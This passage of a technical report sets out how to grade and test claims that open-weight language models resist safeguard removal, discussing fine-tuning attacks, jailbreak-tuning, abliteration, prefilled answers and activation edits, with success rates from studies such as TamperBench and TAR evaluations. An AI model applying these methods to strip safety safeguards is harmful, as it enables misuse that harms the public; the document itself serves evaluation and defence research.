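- ordinary users, who run existing tools and don't modify the weights
- skilled developers, who have a single machine with several GPUs and use public fine-tuning and editing tools
- professional teams, who can fully retrain and edit a model and build systems around it
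- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing are comparable to those of the company that made the model

They add that interaction between these groups matters more than any single group, because a professional team can publish a tampered copy for ordinary users. A grade based on these groups can therefore describe only which of them could remove the safeguard first.

### An illustrative scale

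No standards body has adopted a scale of tamper resistance for open weights. The scale below is an illustration that roughly follows the four kinds of attacker. To earn a grade, a model must withstand every covered attack within the limits of that grade and the grades below it. GPU-hours are hours on an Nvidia H200, the chip O'Brien and colleagues used, and include time spent on searching and failed runs.

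| Grade | Computing | Data | Work and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls to a published method within an hour on one GPU | public | following instructions |
| 1 | Withstands 1 GPU-hour with published methods | public | following instructions |
| 2 | Withstands 100 GPU-hours with any covered method | public | one skilled developer for a week |
| 3 | Withstands 10,000 GPU-hours with any covered method | public, plus what one subject specialist can produce in a month | a team of five for three months |
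| 4 | Removal costs about as much as creating the capability without the model | any | any |

The line between grades 0 and 1 separates safeguards that a casual user can remove from those that take at least some effort to remove. The one-hour limit is arbitrary, and two hours would work as well, but a limit near there makes sense because automated tools can already strip the safeguards from some models within minutes. Most refusal safeguards would probably receive the lowest grades. In Hossain and colleagues' study, each of the 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack without falling below the utility floor.

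Grade 2 represents one capable person with a modest budget. At $4 per GPU-hour, the computing costs about $400, enough for two full runs of O'Brien and colleagues' attack or dozens of short ones. The exact budget is arbitrary. Limiting the attacker to public data is more meaningful, because it separates people who can run a training program from those who can also produce specialist material.

Grade 3 lets attackers use new data, so a model with an ignorance safeguard cannot earn it just because nobody has published the documents an attacker would need. The grade's computing limit depends on what evaluators can afford. An attack that used the full limit would cost about $40,000 in computing, and a well-funded laboratory could pay for several. Almost no one could afford to test a limit a hundred times higher. The data requirement may be the bigger obstacle, since evaluators would have to create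 dangerous material or find a convincing substitute.

The boundary of grade 4 is the least arbitrary because once removing a safeguard costs as much as building the capability, an attacker gains nothing by starting with the protected model. Tse and colleagues similarly describe the aim of tamper-resistant training as making removal more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' attack processed about 9 million tokens per GPU-hour. As a rough estimate, training the same model from scratch on 550 billion tokens at that speed would take about 61,000 GPU-hours, or about $245,000 at the assumed price.

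"Creating" the capability has to exclude downloading a rival model that already has it. Otherwise every weak safeguard would qualify for the top grade whenever another company released an unprotected model.

Nobody could confirm grade 4 for a large model by testing alone, because the test would cost as much as building the model. A developer would also need an argument that covers attacks beyond the tested budget, perhaps using mathematical bounds on how long an attack takes to reach its goal, such as the hitting-time bounds in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

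How the scale applies also depends on a model's size. A very large model might not fit on one GPU for training, so it could earn grade 1 with no special safeguard. That grade is defensible because tampering with the model does take more compute, but the developer shouldn't take credit for it. Publishing the compute needed for the same attack on a version without the safeguard would show how much of the resistance comes from size. Some small models take fewer than 10,000 GPU-hours to train from scratch. For them, grade 3 would require more compute than grade 4, so the scale should stop at grade 2.

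### Keeping strength and evidence apart

The grade describes how strong an attack the model is supposed to withstand. A separate label should describe the grounds for believing it. Three labels would be enough to start with:

- **developer-tested**: the developer ran the attacks and published the results
- **reproduced**: an outside team repeated the developer's attacks and got the same results
- **independently attacked**: an outside team with full access designed its own attacks and used the whole budget

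A model could then be "grade 3, developer-tested" or "grade 1, independently attacked". A reader might reasonably prefer either. The grade 3 model would be much harder to tamper with if its claim were true, but Casper and colleagues' comparison of developers' results with those of outside teams gives good reason to doubt it.

Evidence labels apply only to support for a claim. If an attack is within the budget and others can repeat it, the claim is false, even if an anonymous hobbyist found the attack after a prestigious laboratory had failed to.

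The developer should also publish the known successful attack that used the least compute. Suppose all attacks up to 100 GPU-hours have failed, while one with 2,500 GPU-hours has succeeded within grade 3's other limits. The developer can claim grade 2 but not grade 3, and the true limit lies between 100 and 2,500 GPU-hours. If that attack had taken only 110 GPU-hours, the grade would be the same, but a reader would be much less confident that it would last.

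### A vague claim rewritten

Take the claim "Our model's biology safeguard resists thousands of fine-tuning steps." For an invented model called Example-7B, a full version might look like this:

| Field | Claim |
|---|---|
| Model file | Example-7B-chat, version 1.2, 16-bit weights, with the file's hash |
| Protected outcome | Answering specialist questions about biological threats from memory, measured by the 1,076-question version of WMDP-Bio |
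| Attacks covered | Full and low-rank fine-tuning on any data within the budget, including several rounds in succession |
| Attacks excluded | Activation editing, merging with other models, and supplying relevant documents in the prompt |
| Budget | 100 GPU-hours including search, public data, one skilled developer, one week |
| Harm threshold | 40 percent correct (guessing gives 25, and the model without the safeguard scores 55) |
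| Utility floor | 39.6 percent on MMLU-Pro, which is 90 percent of the released model's 44 |
| Strength | Grade 2 for fine-tuning only |
| Evidence | Independently attacked: 40 separate attempts, each with the full budget, and no success |
| Cheapest known success | None |
| Expiry | 12 months after release, or sooner if someone publishes a successful attack within the budget |

The new claim no longer specifies a number of steps, so a tester can use any number, at any learning rate, as long as the test stays within the budget. If 70 steps are enough to refute the claim, the developer can't object that the learning rate was too high.

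The exclusions make the claim look less impressive, but they let readers see exactly where to be careful. This model could fail immediately if someone edited its activations or gave it a virology textbook to consult, and the developer's claim would still be true.

If a result is close to the threshold, the tester should repeat the measurement before declaring the claim false, preferably with new questions of the same kind. On 1,076 questions, a model whose true score is 38 percent could score 40 percent by luck, and a tester who tries hundreds of attacks and keeps the best result is quite likely to find a lucky one.

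### What forty failed attacks show

The 40 failed attempts in the example sound convincing, and statistics can show roughly how much they are worth. Suppose the outside team drew each attempt at random and independently from a defined range of attacks, and that a proportion p of the attacks in this range would succeed. The probability that all 40 fail is (1 − p)⁴⁰. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with 40 failures, set this probability to 5 percent:

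(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

After 40 failures in a row, the 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate is about 7.2 percent. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes. Dividing 3 by the number of failures approximates the bound, giving 7.5 percent here. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 300 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

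An attack success rate of 7.2 percent would mean very poor protection. If 40 attackers each made one random attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed is 95 percent. Even at a rate of 1 percent, it would be about 33 percent. The claim is that no attack within the budget succeeds, which requires a rate of exactly zero, and no number of failed random attempts can establish that.

The bound also depends on the range of attacks. If the team had drawn all 40 attempts from learning rates that were too low to work, it would have learned almost nothing about higher ones. The TAR model that Rosati and colleagues attacked resisted at the lowest of five learning rates and failed quickly at the other four, so this could easily happen.

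The most serious limitation is that real attackers don't choose settings at random. They see which attempts come closest and try something similar next. Suppose there are 1,000 possible settings in a row, only one defeats the safeguard, and the harm score rises steadily toward it from either side. Forty random attempts would find that setting only 4 percent of the time, but an attacker who followed the scores could repeatedly rule out part of the row and find it in fewer than 20. The proportion of successful settings is 0.1 percent in both cases, so a bound on that proportion is very little help in predicting whether an attacker who learns from each result will succeed.

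Hossain and colleagues also ran 40 trials for each pairing of attack and model in their main tests, but they used a program that chooses new settings based on earlier results. Even if all 40 trials failed, the 7.2 percent bound would not apply, because the trials were neither random nor independent. Those failures would probably be better evidence of resistance than 40 failures with randomly chosen settings, since a guided search is more like what an attacker would do, but there is no simple formula for how much better. A developer who reports "40 failed attempts" should therefore say how the testers chose the settings, and give a percentage only if they chose at random.

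## How to test a claim about fine-tuning

A test of a fine-tuning claim should report the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded and the largest budget at which every attack failed. To find these figures, a tester freezes the model, measures it before any tampering, attacks it in several ways with many settings, and discards the attacks that ruined it. Most of these steps guard against mistakes researchers have already made.

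### Before the first attack

The developer first freezes the model file, the harm test, the method of marking answers, the harm threshold and the utility floor. If the developer later changes the model file, even to correct a fault, the earlier results are for a different model, so testing has to start again.

The tester then measures the untouched model's harm and general ability. Otherwise, the tester could easily blame an attack for harm that was already there. One Mistral chat model that Hossain and colleagues tested averaged 0.64 on StrongREJECT, their 0-to-1 harm score, before any tampering. The worst attack raised that to 0.90, an increase of 0.26.

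The tester also needs a control, a comparable model with a safeguard that people already know how to remove. For a refusal claim, this could be the same model with standard refusal training. For a biology claim, it could be a model trained with one of the weaker unlearning methods. If an attack fails against the control too, its failure against the protected model shows only that the attack is weak.

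### Choosing the attacks

Nobody can try every way of fine-tuning a model, so the tester picks several families of attack that differ in their data and in how much of the model they change. TamperBench, the toolkit that Hossain and colleagues built, has eight fine-tuning families:

- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless text, which imitate accidental damage
- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful examples
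- fine-tuning on harmful examples translated into French, to see whether the damage carries over to other languages
- three forms of jailbreak-tuning

A ninth attack perturbs the model's activations and involves no fine-tuning, so a claim about fine-tuning alone would not cover it.

At least one attack family should be new to the developer. Many defences train the model against simulated attacks, and the model can learn to resist those attacks specifically. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that TAR, a defence of this kind, resisted a wide range of attacks but was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. Ideally, somebody other than the developer chooses the new families after the freeze.

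### Searching for settings that work

Within each family, the tester still has to choose a learning rate, a number of steps and several other settings, and a poor choice can make a weak safeguard look strong. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 guided trials of up to 1,024 steps for each pairing of 21 models with eight fine-tuning attacks, a total of 6,720 trials.

The researchers ran the activation attack with settings that earlier work had found effective. They did not search for better ones, because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run. The attack's comparatively mild results on the larger models are therefore weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results.

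From each set of 40 trials, the researchers discarded any in which the model lost more than 10 percent of its original MMLU-Pro score, and kept the most harmful of the rest. This rule is sensible, but they applied it only after the search, which optimized for harm alone. The search could have spent many of its trials on settings that made the model harmful but degraded it too much to pass, and missed gentler settings that would have passed. The true worst case may therefore be more harmful than the one they found. Building the 10 percent limit into the search would make better use of the same number of trials.

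A search also has to vary the settings that affect the result. In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials with each of three versions of a LoRA attack on a Llama 3.1 model. The basic version reached a harm score of about 0.63. Adding two more optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, did not help. Enlarging the harmful dataset from 64 examples to 3,000 raised the best score to around 0.7. A tester with a limited budget should probably add data before trying more optimisers.

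TamperBench measures how harmful a model can become, whereas a graded claim concerns how few resources an attacker needs to reach a fixed level of harm. The same trials can be used to measure both if the tester records the resources each one used. Searching in stages, for example with 1, 10 and then 100 GPU-hours, helps because a single large search may find an attack that needs a lot of compute and overlook one that needs little.

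### What TamperBench found

Every model's worst-case harm score exceeded 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The malicious fine-tuning families were all effective on average:

| Attack family | Average harm score across models |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, "competing objectives" form | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.82 |
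| LoRA on harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, "backdoor" form | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, "style modulation" form | 0.76 |

With averages this close, the choice of family mattered less for these models than one might expect. It would probably matter more for a model whose defence blocked only some families.

Most of the models were small, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so Hossain and colleagues also ran shorter searches on two larger ones. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion reached 0.93, so size alone gave them no protection.

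Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with a defence already built in, and the researchers used the weights each defence's inventors had released. TAR did best, with a worst-case harm score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused an average of 38 percent of harmful requests, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model, so TAR did provide some resistance to tampering.

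But this model scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, instead of 45. The utility floor, 90 percent of that score, is roughly 16 percent, and guessing scores about 10 percent because each question has ten options. An attack could therefore meet the floor and leave a model that barely beats guessing. A developer could not reasonably advertise the 0.12 without also reporting the loss of ability.

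Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harm from malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both models reported for this comparison. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

An outside team that rebuilds a defence can make mistakes, and a bad result is then weak evidence against the original. Hossain and colleagues checked their rebuilt defences for such mistakes. In a preliminary test, for instance, their version of Booster cut the harm score of an attacked Llama 2 model from 0.18 to 0.03. Their version of RSN-Tune did not help against harmless fine-tuning, but they found no benefit with the inventors' code either. Testers can avoid this uncertainty if the developer supplies a frozen model file.

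### A weaker attack

Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers than the ones in the main tests. Hossain and colleagues also tested two of them, Booster and a variant of TAR, against a weaker attack of at most 64 training steps on data that was 2 percent harmful.

They first searched for the strongest attack within those limits on each undefended model. They then tuned the defence's settings against that attack. Finally, they searched again for attacks on the tuned model. This last step is essential because a defence tuned against one attack may stop only that one.

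Some tuned defences lowered harm scores. Booster worked best on a Qwen model, where the score fell to almost zero, but on a Llama 3 base model it lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. The TAR variant lowered the score of a Llama 3 chat model from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of the six combinations of model and defence. However, tuning did not help against the full-strength attack.

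These results would support a claim about customers who fine-tune on mostly harmless data, but not any claim about someone who wants to remove the safeguard, since that person has no reason to use 98 percent harmless data.

### Recording the whole training path

A tester who measures a model only before and after an attack can miss how long it resisted. Suppose two models start equally safe and are equally unsafe after 500 steps. If one became unsafe after 50 steps and the other after 400, the second is much more resistant.

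Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure the model every 100 steps. They define safety S as the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability C as its average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance score at step t is the product of the two:

TRS(t) = S(t) × C(t)

The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is the area under this curve over an attack of T steps:

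TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published TRI values all lie between 0 and 1, so the TRI is evidently the area divided by the length of the attack, which makes it an average. It multiplies safety by capability at each step so that a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time.

Suppose C stays at 0.6 for two models. In the first, S stays at 0.7 until step 400, then drops to 0.3 by step 500. In the second, S drops from 0.7 to 0.3 in the first 100 steps and stays there. With linear interpolation between measurements, the first model's TRI is 0.396 and the second's is 0.204.

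Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models this way, using four attacks of 500 steps. Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, came first with 0.358, although it has no special defence, and TAR came last. A Llama 3 model with a defence called LAT scored 0.321, just ahead of an undefended Llama 3.1 model at 0.316. That difference is too small to mean much, because each test had only 100 questions and the standard error on a single score can be as high as 5 percentage points. The two models also come from different versions of Llama.

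The TRI is useful for comparing models, but it can't establish whether a graded claim is true. A claim fails if the model crosses the harm threshold at any point while staying above the utility floor, and the TRI is an average, so it can hide such a point. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models did not degrade steadily and sometimes recovered for a while. An attacker can stop when the model is most harmful and keep that copy. The intermediate measurements are therefore more useful than their average, because they show the first step at which the attack succeeded and so how much fine-tuning it took.

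### Repeating the attack with new seeds

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A number called a seed fixes these choices, so repeating a run with the same seed gives the same result. A different seed can change the result a lot.

RepNoise, a defence that tries to make a model's internal representation of harmful text look like random noise, is the clearest example of a result that depends on the random seed. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that the defence withstood three passes through the harmful data with one seed, but failed after one pass with another seed at the same learning rate. The paper calls this a limitation and explains that its main results all use a single standard seed, partly because the method is so sensitive.

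*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compares RepNoise with its own defence, BECON, and shows how one seed can reverse a ranking. These are the harm scores after two attacks, where lower is better for the defender:

| Attack and defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer attack, RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 |
| Longer attack, BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
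| Different learning rate, RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 |
| Different learning rate, BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 |

RepNoise wins both comparisons on the first seed and loses both on the other two seeds. But the BECON paper repeats only the two comparisons that BECON had lost. The experiment's other results still depend on one seed, and some of them might also change with more seeds.

When testing a claim about resistance, the tester should report the score for every seed instead of summarizing them with an average. RepNoise averages 32.3 against the longer attack, but an attacker who tries three seeds keeps the model that scored 44.4. The tester should also count the resources used for all the seeds.

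A developer also uses a seed when training the defence, and can pick a lucky one. Picking one is fair if the claim covers a single released file, because everyone gets the file trained with that seed. If the claim is that the method works in general, the developer has to train the defence several times with different seeds and let testers attack each version.

### Reporting the result

Take the invented model from the earlier example of a graded claim, Example-7B. Its developer says that no attack within 100 GPU-hours, including failed runs, will bring its biology score to 40 percent while keeping its MMLU-Pro score at 39.6 percent or above. Four searches might go like this:

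| GPU-hours | Highest biology score | MMLU-Pro | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 43 | Failed, because the harm score is too low |
| 60 | 52 | 28 | Discarded, because the model is below the utility floor |
| 100 | 41, then 37 on new questions | 41 | Failed, because the result did not hold up |
| 400 | 48, then 47 on new questions | 42 | Succeeded, but outside the budget |

The claim survives. The largest budget that failed is 100 GPU-hours, and the smallest that succeeded is 400. If the records of the last search show that the model had already crossed the threshold after 250 GPU-hours without falling below the floor, the smallest successful budget becomes 250.

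The second search produced a very harmful model that was too damaged to count. A slightly gentler attack might produce one that does count, so a tester who records the search as a failure and stops there is probably giving up too early.

### TAR, a claim that shrank

TAR is the best example so far of a public claim about tamper resistance meeting outside tests. Its developers start by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. They then repeat a cycle, 750 times in the biology version:

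1. Simulate a fine-tuning attack of 64 steps on the current model.
2. Measure how well the attacked model predicts hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. In the same adjustment, hold the model's behaviour on harmless text as steady as possible.

Write θ for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. TAR looks for the θ that minimises

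λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

L₁ is low when the attacked model still lacks the targeted knowledge, and L₂ is low when the unattacked model still works normally. E is the average over the simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the model 64 steps later is impractical, so TAR treats the attack's changes to the model as fixed when it adjusts θ.

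The choice of L₁ was crucial. When TAR's developers tried an earlier approach, which rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for the first few steps and then the attack recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions as evenly as it can over all possible next words.

The first version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, from August 2024, said in its abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after "thousands" of steps. It described 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The version that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 says "hundreds" of steps and describes up to 26 attacks, which by default run for 500 steps. It gives these scores on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25 percent:

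| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. RMU, an unlearning method, started at 31.2 percent in biology and averaged 64.9 percent after the same attacks. However, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points, and its refusal version was much less effective. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for ordinary refusal training. TamperBench measures refusals, so its modest result for TAR fits with the developers' own findings.

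The biology average is also easy to misread. A mean of 35 percent over 26 attacks could come from 21 that failed completely, at 28 percent, and five that succeeded, at 65 percent. The paper shows the result of each attack, and some did recover much of the knowledge. A claim that no attack succeeds depends on the worst result, but most people would quote the table's average.

The developers also changed the model between the two versions. In October 2024, they announced on the web page for TAR's code (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024, *tamper-resistance*) that they had found contamination in one of their training datasets. They trained a new biology model and asked people to use it for evaluations. "TAR" can therefore refer to at least two biology models, so test results are hard to interpret unless the testers say which one they used.

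An outside re-evaluation followed in December 2024. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used case studies of defences, including TAR, to argue that people should not yet rely on such methods. Casper and colleagues cite this work as finding that results depend heavily on the attack's settings, and that models whose defences survive repeated fine-tuning tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. Qi and colleagues advise researchers to "carefully cabin claims to more constrained, well-defined, and rigorously examined threat models".

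The later version of the TAR paper does some of this by naming 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker. Even the claim that TAR resists hundreds of steps may be too broad. It holds for many attacks, but a TAR model failed quickly at most of the learning rates that Rosati and colleagues tried.

### Signs of a faulty test

The results often show whether the tester tried too narrow a range of settings. If the harm score rises steadily toward one edge of the range and peaks there, the range was too small. Abrupt jumps in the score between neighbouring settings are another warning sign, because a successful attack may lie between two that failed.

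The appendix is also worth reading. The RepNoise paper reports a fine-tuning attack that defeated its method, with a harm score of 0.74, only in its appendix. It explains that the main results omit this attack to illustrate "learning rates and sample sizes where other methods were successful". The paper is open about the omission, but a reader who saw only the main results would overestimate the defence.

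A broken model can look safe because it gives useless answers to everything. The easiest sign to spot is accuracy below chance. In TamperTest, the TAR model had an average safety score of 0.917, which means it answered only about 8 percent of the biology questions correctly. Random guessing would get a quarter of them right and score about 0.75, so TAR was probably failing to give valid answers. Its average capability of 0.144 also suggests this. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe this as a severe collapse in capability, and it is why TAR came last despite its high safety score.

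Weak models can cause the same confusion without being broken. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model in TamperBench had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for another more than ten times its size. Hossain and colleagues split the score into its parts and found that the two models refused about equally often, but the smaller one gave less specific and less convincing answers.

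Reading a few answers can quickly reveal when a low harm score reflects incoherent output. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from a Qwen3 chat model before any attack and found five refusals and five incoherent replies. An automated judge would have given all ten a low harm score. Ten answers are too few to estimate a rate, but enough to show that something is wrong.

The choice of judge can also change a test's result. Hossain and colleagues scored the same kinds of attack twice, once with a general-purpose language model following written criteria and once with a smaller model trained to imitate its scores. One Qwen3 model averaged 0.76 with the first judge and 0.62 with the second, so the choice of judge would decide whether it crossed a harm threshold of 0.7. The two judges ranked the models by harmfulness in mostly the same order, so the choice matters less for a ranking than for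 a claim with a fixed threshold.

General ability tests need the same scrutiny. The program that graded MMLU-Pro looked for the letter of the chosen option, but the TAR model gave no letter in 22 percent of its responses, often writing out the text of an answer instead. A more flexible grader raised the model's score from 18 to 24 percent, still far below the undefended model's. Across the other tests, the two graders agreed 98.4 percent of the time. A simple grader is usually good enough, but the tester should check it on the models that behave most strangely.

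Another error, harder to spot from the results alone, is to count an attack as an independent test after patching the defence against it. The patch improves the defence, but the attack no longer shows how well the defence handles attacks the developer hasn't seen. TAR's developers say that they added some of their attacks over time, after finding ones that broke earlier versions. This is good engineering, and they call this kind of stress testing critical, but it makes their final list of attacks a less independent test. A sign of this problem is that the defence performs much better against the attacks used during development than against new ones. Testers can only measure that gap if the developer publishes both lists, or if somebody else keeps a few attacks back until the model is final.

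The training data can also cause what looks like a fault in the defence. After CTRL badly damaged the Llama models' general ability, Hossain and colleagues trained a model on the same harmless data without CTRL's special procedure, and found a similar collapse. Without this extra run, they would have blamed the method, but the training data or settings probably caused the damage, so other versions of CTRL might do better.

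### Developers' figures and outside figures

Most of these errors make a defence look stronger than it is. This helps explain why, as Casper and colleagues describe, developers report higher figures than the several hundred fine-tuning steps that outside tests support. Fine-tuning usually undoes ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps.

Part of this gap may come from the units, because developers often count training examples, in the thousands or tens of thousands, rather than steps. A step normally uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples, so a developer who reports resistance to 5,000 examples and an outsider who reports failure after 300 such steps might almost agree. But units cannot explain the gap for TAR, where the developers and the outside testers both counted steps.

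A more likely explanation is that the two groups look for different things. Developers want to know whether a defence works, and tend to test it under conditions like those they designed it for. Outsiders can study the finished defence and need to find only one weakness. They may also be more likely to publish when they break a defence than when they fail, which would make the outside figures too pessimistic. Models trained on filtered data may be an exception to the pattern, though most of the evidence comes from their developers.

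Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps cost only tens of dollars. If so, resisting 3,000 steps instead of 300 could add only tens of dollars to the cost of an attack, which might not matter much to an attacker unless they also have trouble finding the data.

At these low prices, developers have little excuse for a poor test. A 40-trial search at $30 a run costs $1,200. A developer who could afford to train a model with billions of parameters can afford to run that search for every attack family in the claim and to pay an outside team to repeat it.

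## How to test a claim about activation editing and other changes without training

A model that withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning can still lose its refusals in minutes, because some attacks involve no fine-tuning. An attacker can edit the weights directly, change the activations while the model runs, or write the beginning of the model's answer. A budget counted in fine-tuning steps doesn't limit these attacks.

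Kuo and colleagues, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied five fine-tuning defences to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and attacked each version in two ways. Fine-tuning on partly harmful data succeeded on 77 percent of harmful requests with no defence and on 50 percent with TAR, the best of the five. Abliteration, which edits refusals out of the weights without training, succeeded on 99 percent with no defence and on 79 to 98 percent with a defence, depending on which one.

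Preparing such an edit takes little computing. Kuo and colleagues used 256 example prompts. If these average 50 tokens, running them through the model once takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, roughly 60,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' main fine-tuning attack. Most of the work is trying different settings and checking the results.

### What to count instead of steps

A budget for these attacks should cover four things:

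- the number of settings searched, including those that failed
- the number of example prompts needed to prepare the edit
- computing time, including the search
- the lasting loss of ability in the edited model

The illustrative scale already counts computing in GPU-hours, so its limits apply here too. But a whole search may take only a few GPU-hours, and then the number of settings searched is more informative. Kuo and colleagues searched 96 settings on their largest models. Young (2026) searched 100 settings for each model and method in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, using 1,000 example prompts. Both studies took their example prompts from public collections, so a claim that holds only against attackers with fewer than a few hundred prompts is worth very little.

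A tester has to measure an edited model's abilities directly, because edits often do little damage but some do much more. When Kuo and colleagues applied a single edit to all requests, scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the TAR model's score rose by one point. Young accepted only edits that barely changed the model's first word on harmless prompts, but one edit to a Gemma 4 model still lowered its scores on five ability tests by an average of 21.4 points.

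The attacker may accept even a large loss, because they can keep an untouched copy of the model for everything else. This is another reason to base the utility floor on abilities that the harmful task requires.

### Two cheap methods against protected models

Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration and prefilled answers against TAR and SEAM, the self-destructing defence, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They report that the rate of harmful answers rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. The ICML 2026 version, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, gives the upper end as 97 percent. The largest TAR model was an exception to the low starting rate, as it gave harmful answers to 29 percent of one set of requests before any attack.

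On the largest models, abliteration raised the attack success rate more than a prefilled answer did. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, the rate against SEAM rose from 2 percent to 6 percent with a prefilled answer and to 73 percent with abliteration. Against TAR, it rose from 5 percent to 9 percent with a prefilled answer and to 26 percent with abliteration.

Ten settings, selected for their success on separate prompts, recovered an average of 85 percent of what all 96 achieved, while 20 random settings recovered 60 percent. Selecting the best ten required trying all 96 first, so the fair count is 96 settings for the first attacker and ten for an attacker who already has the list of the best ten.

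*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, another ICML paper from 2026, tested two attacks on three models: Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining, and a small Llama 3.2 model with a self-destructing safeguard. One attack combined a prefilled answer with a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The other changed the model's internal representations to suppress refusals. Harmful responses increased substantially, and the safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning were brittle. The paper recommends testing models against changes to prompts, representations and weights before release.

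Che and colleagues would not count prefilling the model's answer as tampering, because it changes only the model's input. But anyone who can run the weights can do it, so developers who make a tamper-resistance claim should state whether it covers prefilled answers.

TamperBench's comparatively mild result for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters came from the embedding attack, the only one of its nine attacks that doesn't use fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues class it as an attack on internal representations, but it works by finding an artificial input that nobody could type. TamperBench doesn't test abliteration, which edits refusals out of the weights, so the mild result is no evidence that the same models would resist it.

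### One failed edit proves little

Young compared older and newer releases of five model families or sizes to see whether abliteration was getting harder. After each search, a separate judge model counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search.

The result depended heavily on the method. One edit left Gemma 4 refusing 90.1 percent of the prompts, slightly more than before the edit, while another left it refusing 0.6 percent. A developer who had tried only the first edit could have honestly reported almost perfect resistance.

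The result also depended on the prompts. After one family of edits, the newer Gemma model refused requests for malicious code 49 percentage points more often than its predecessor, but refused the other prompts 7 points less often. Some variation was due to chance. When the searches were repeated on two smaller models, the results typically varied by about 9 points from run to run.

Young tried 100 settings per method and still did not find the worst case. Edited copies of the newer OLMo and Qwen models that other people had already published refused only 0.7 and 1.4 percent of the prompts, compared with 10.8 and 14.0 percent after Young's most successful edits. A tester should include public tampered copies in the evaluation, if there are any, since they are easy to find and may beat the tester's own attacks.

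### The best of 96 attempts

Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 edited models gave a harmful answer. This combined success rate can be much higher than that of any single edited model. Against SEAM, the edited model that had done best on separate prompts succeeded on only 8 percent of the HarmBench requests, while the best five together succeeded on 90 percent and all 96 on 93 percent.

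Whether 8 or 93 percent is the right figure depends on the attacker. Someone who needs one answer can ask all 96 models, provided they can recognise a good answer among the bad ones. Someone who downloads a tampered copy has only one model. A claim should specify which kind of attacker it covers, and a tester should preferably report both figures.

Taking the best of many attempts also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of safe answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 96 attempts is

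1 − 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 62 percent

Real mistakes tend to recur on the same prompts, so the effect is probably smaller. A tester can measure it by sampling 96 answers to each prompt from the unedited model and scoring them the same way.

Kuo and colleagues' figures for TAR vary enough to call for care. On the same Llama model, with BeaverTails requests, abliteration succeeded 26 percent of the time in one experiment and 83 percent in another. The two experiments used different judges, though the defence may also have been trained differently. The paper also gives both 33 and 77 percent for what appears to be the same TAR result on HarmBench.

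### Compliance and useful content

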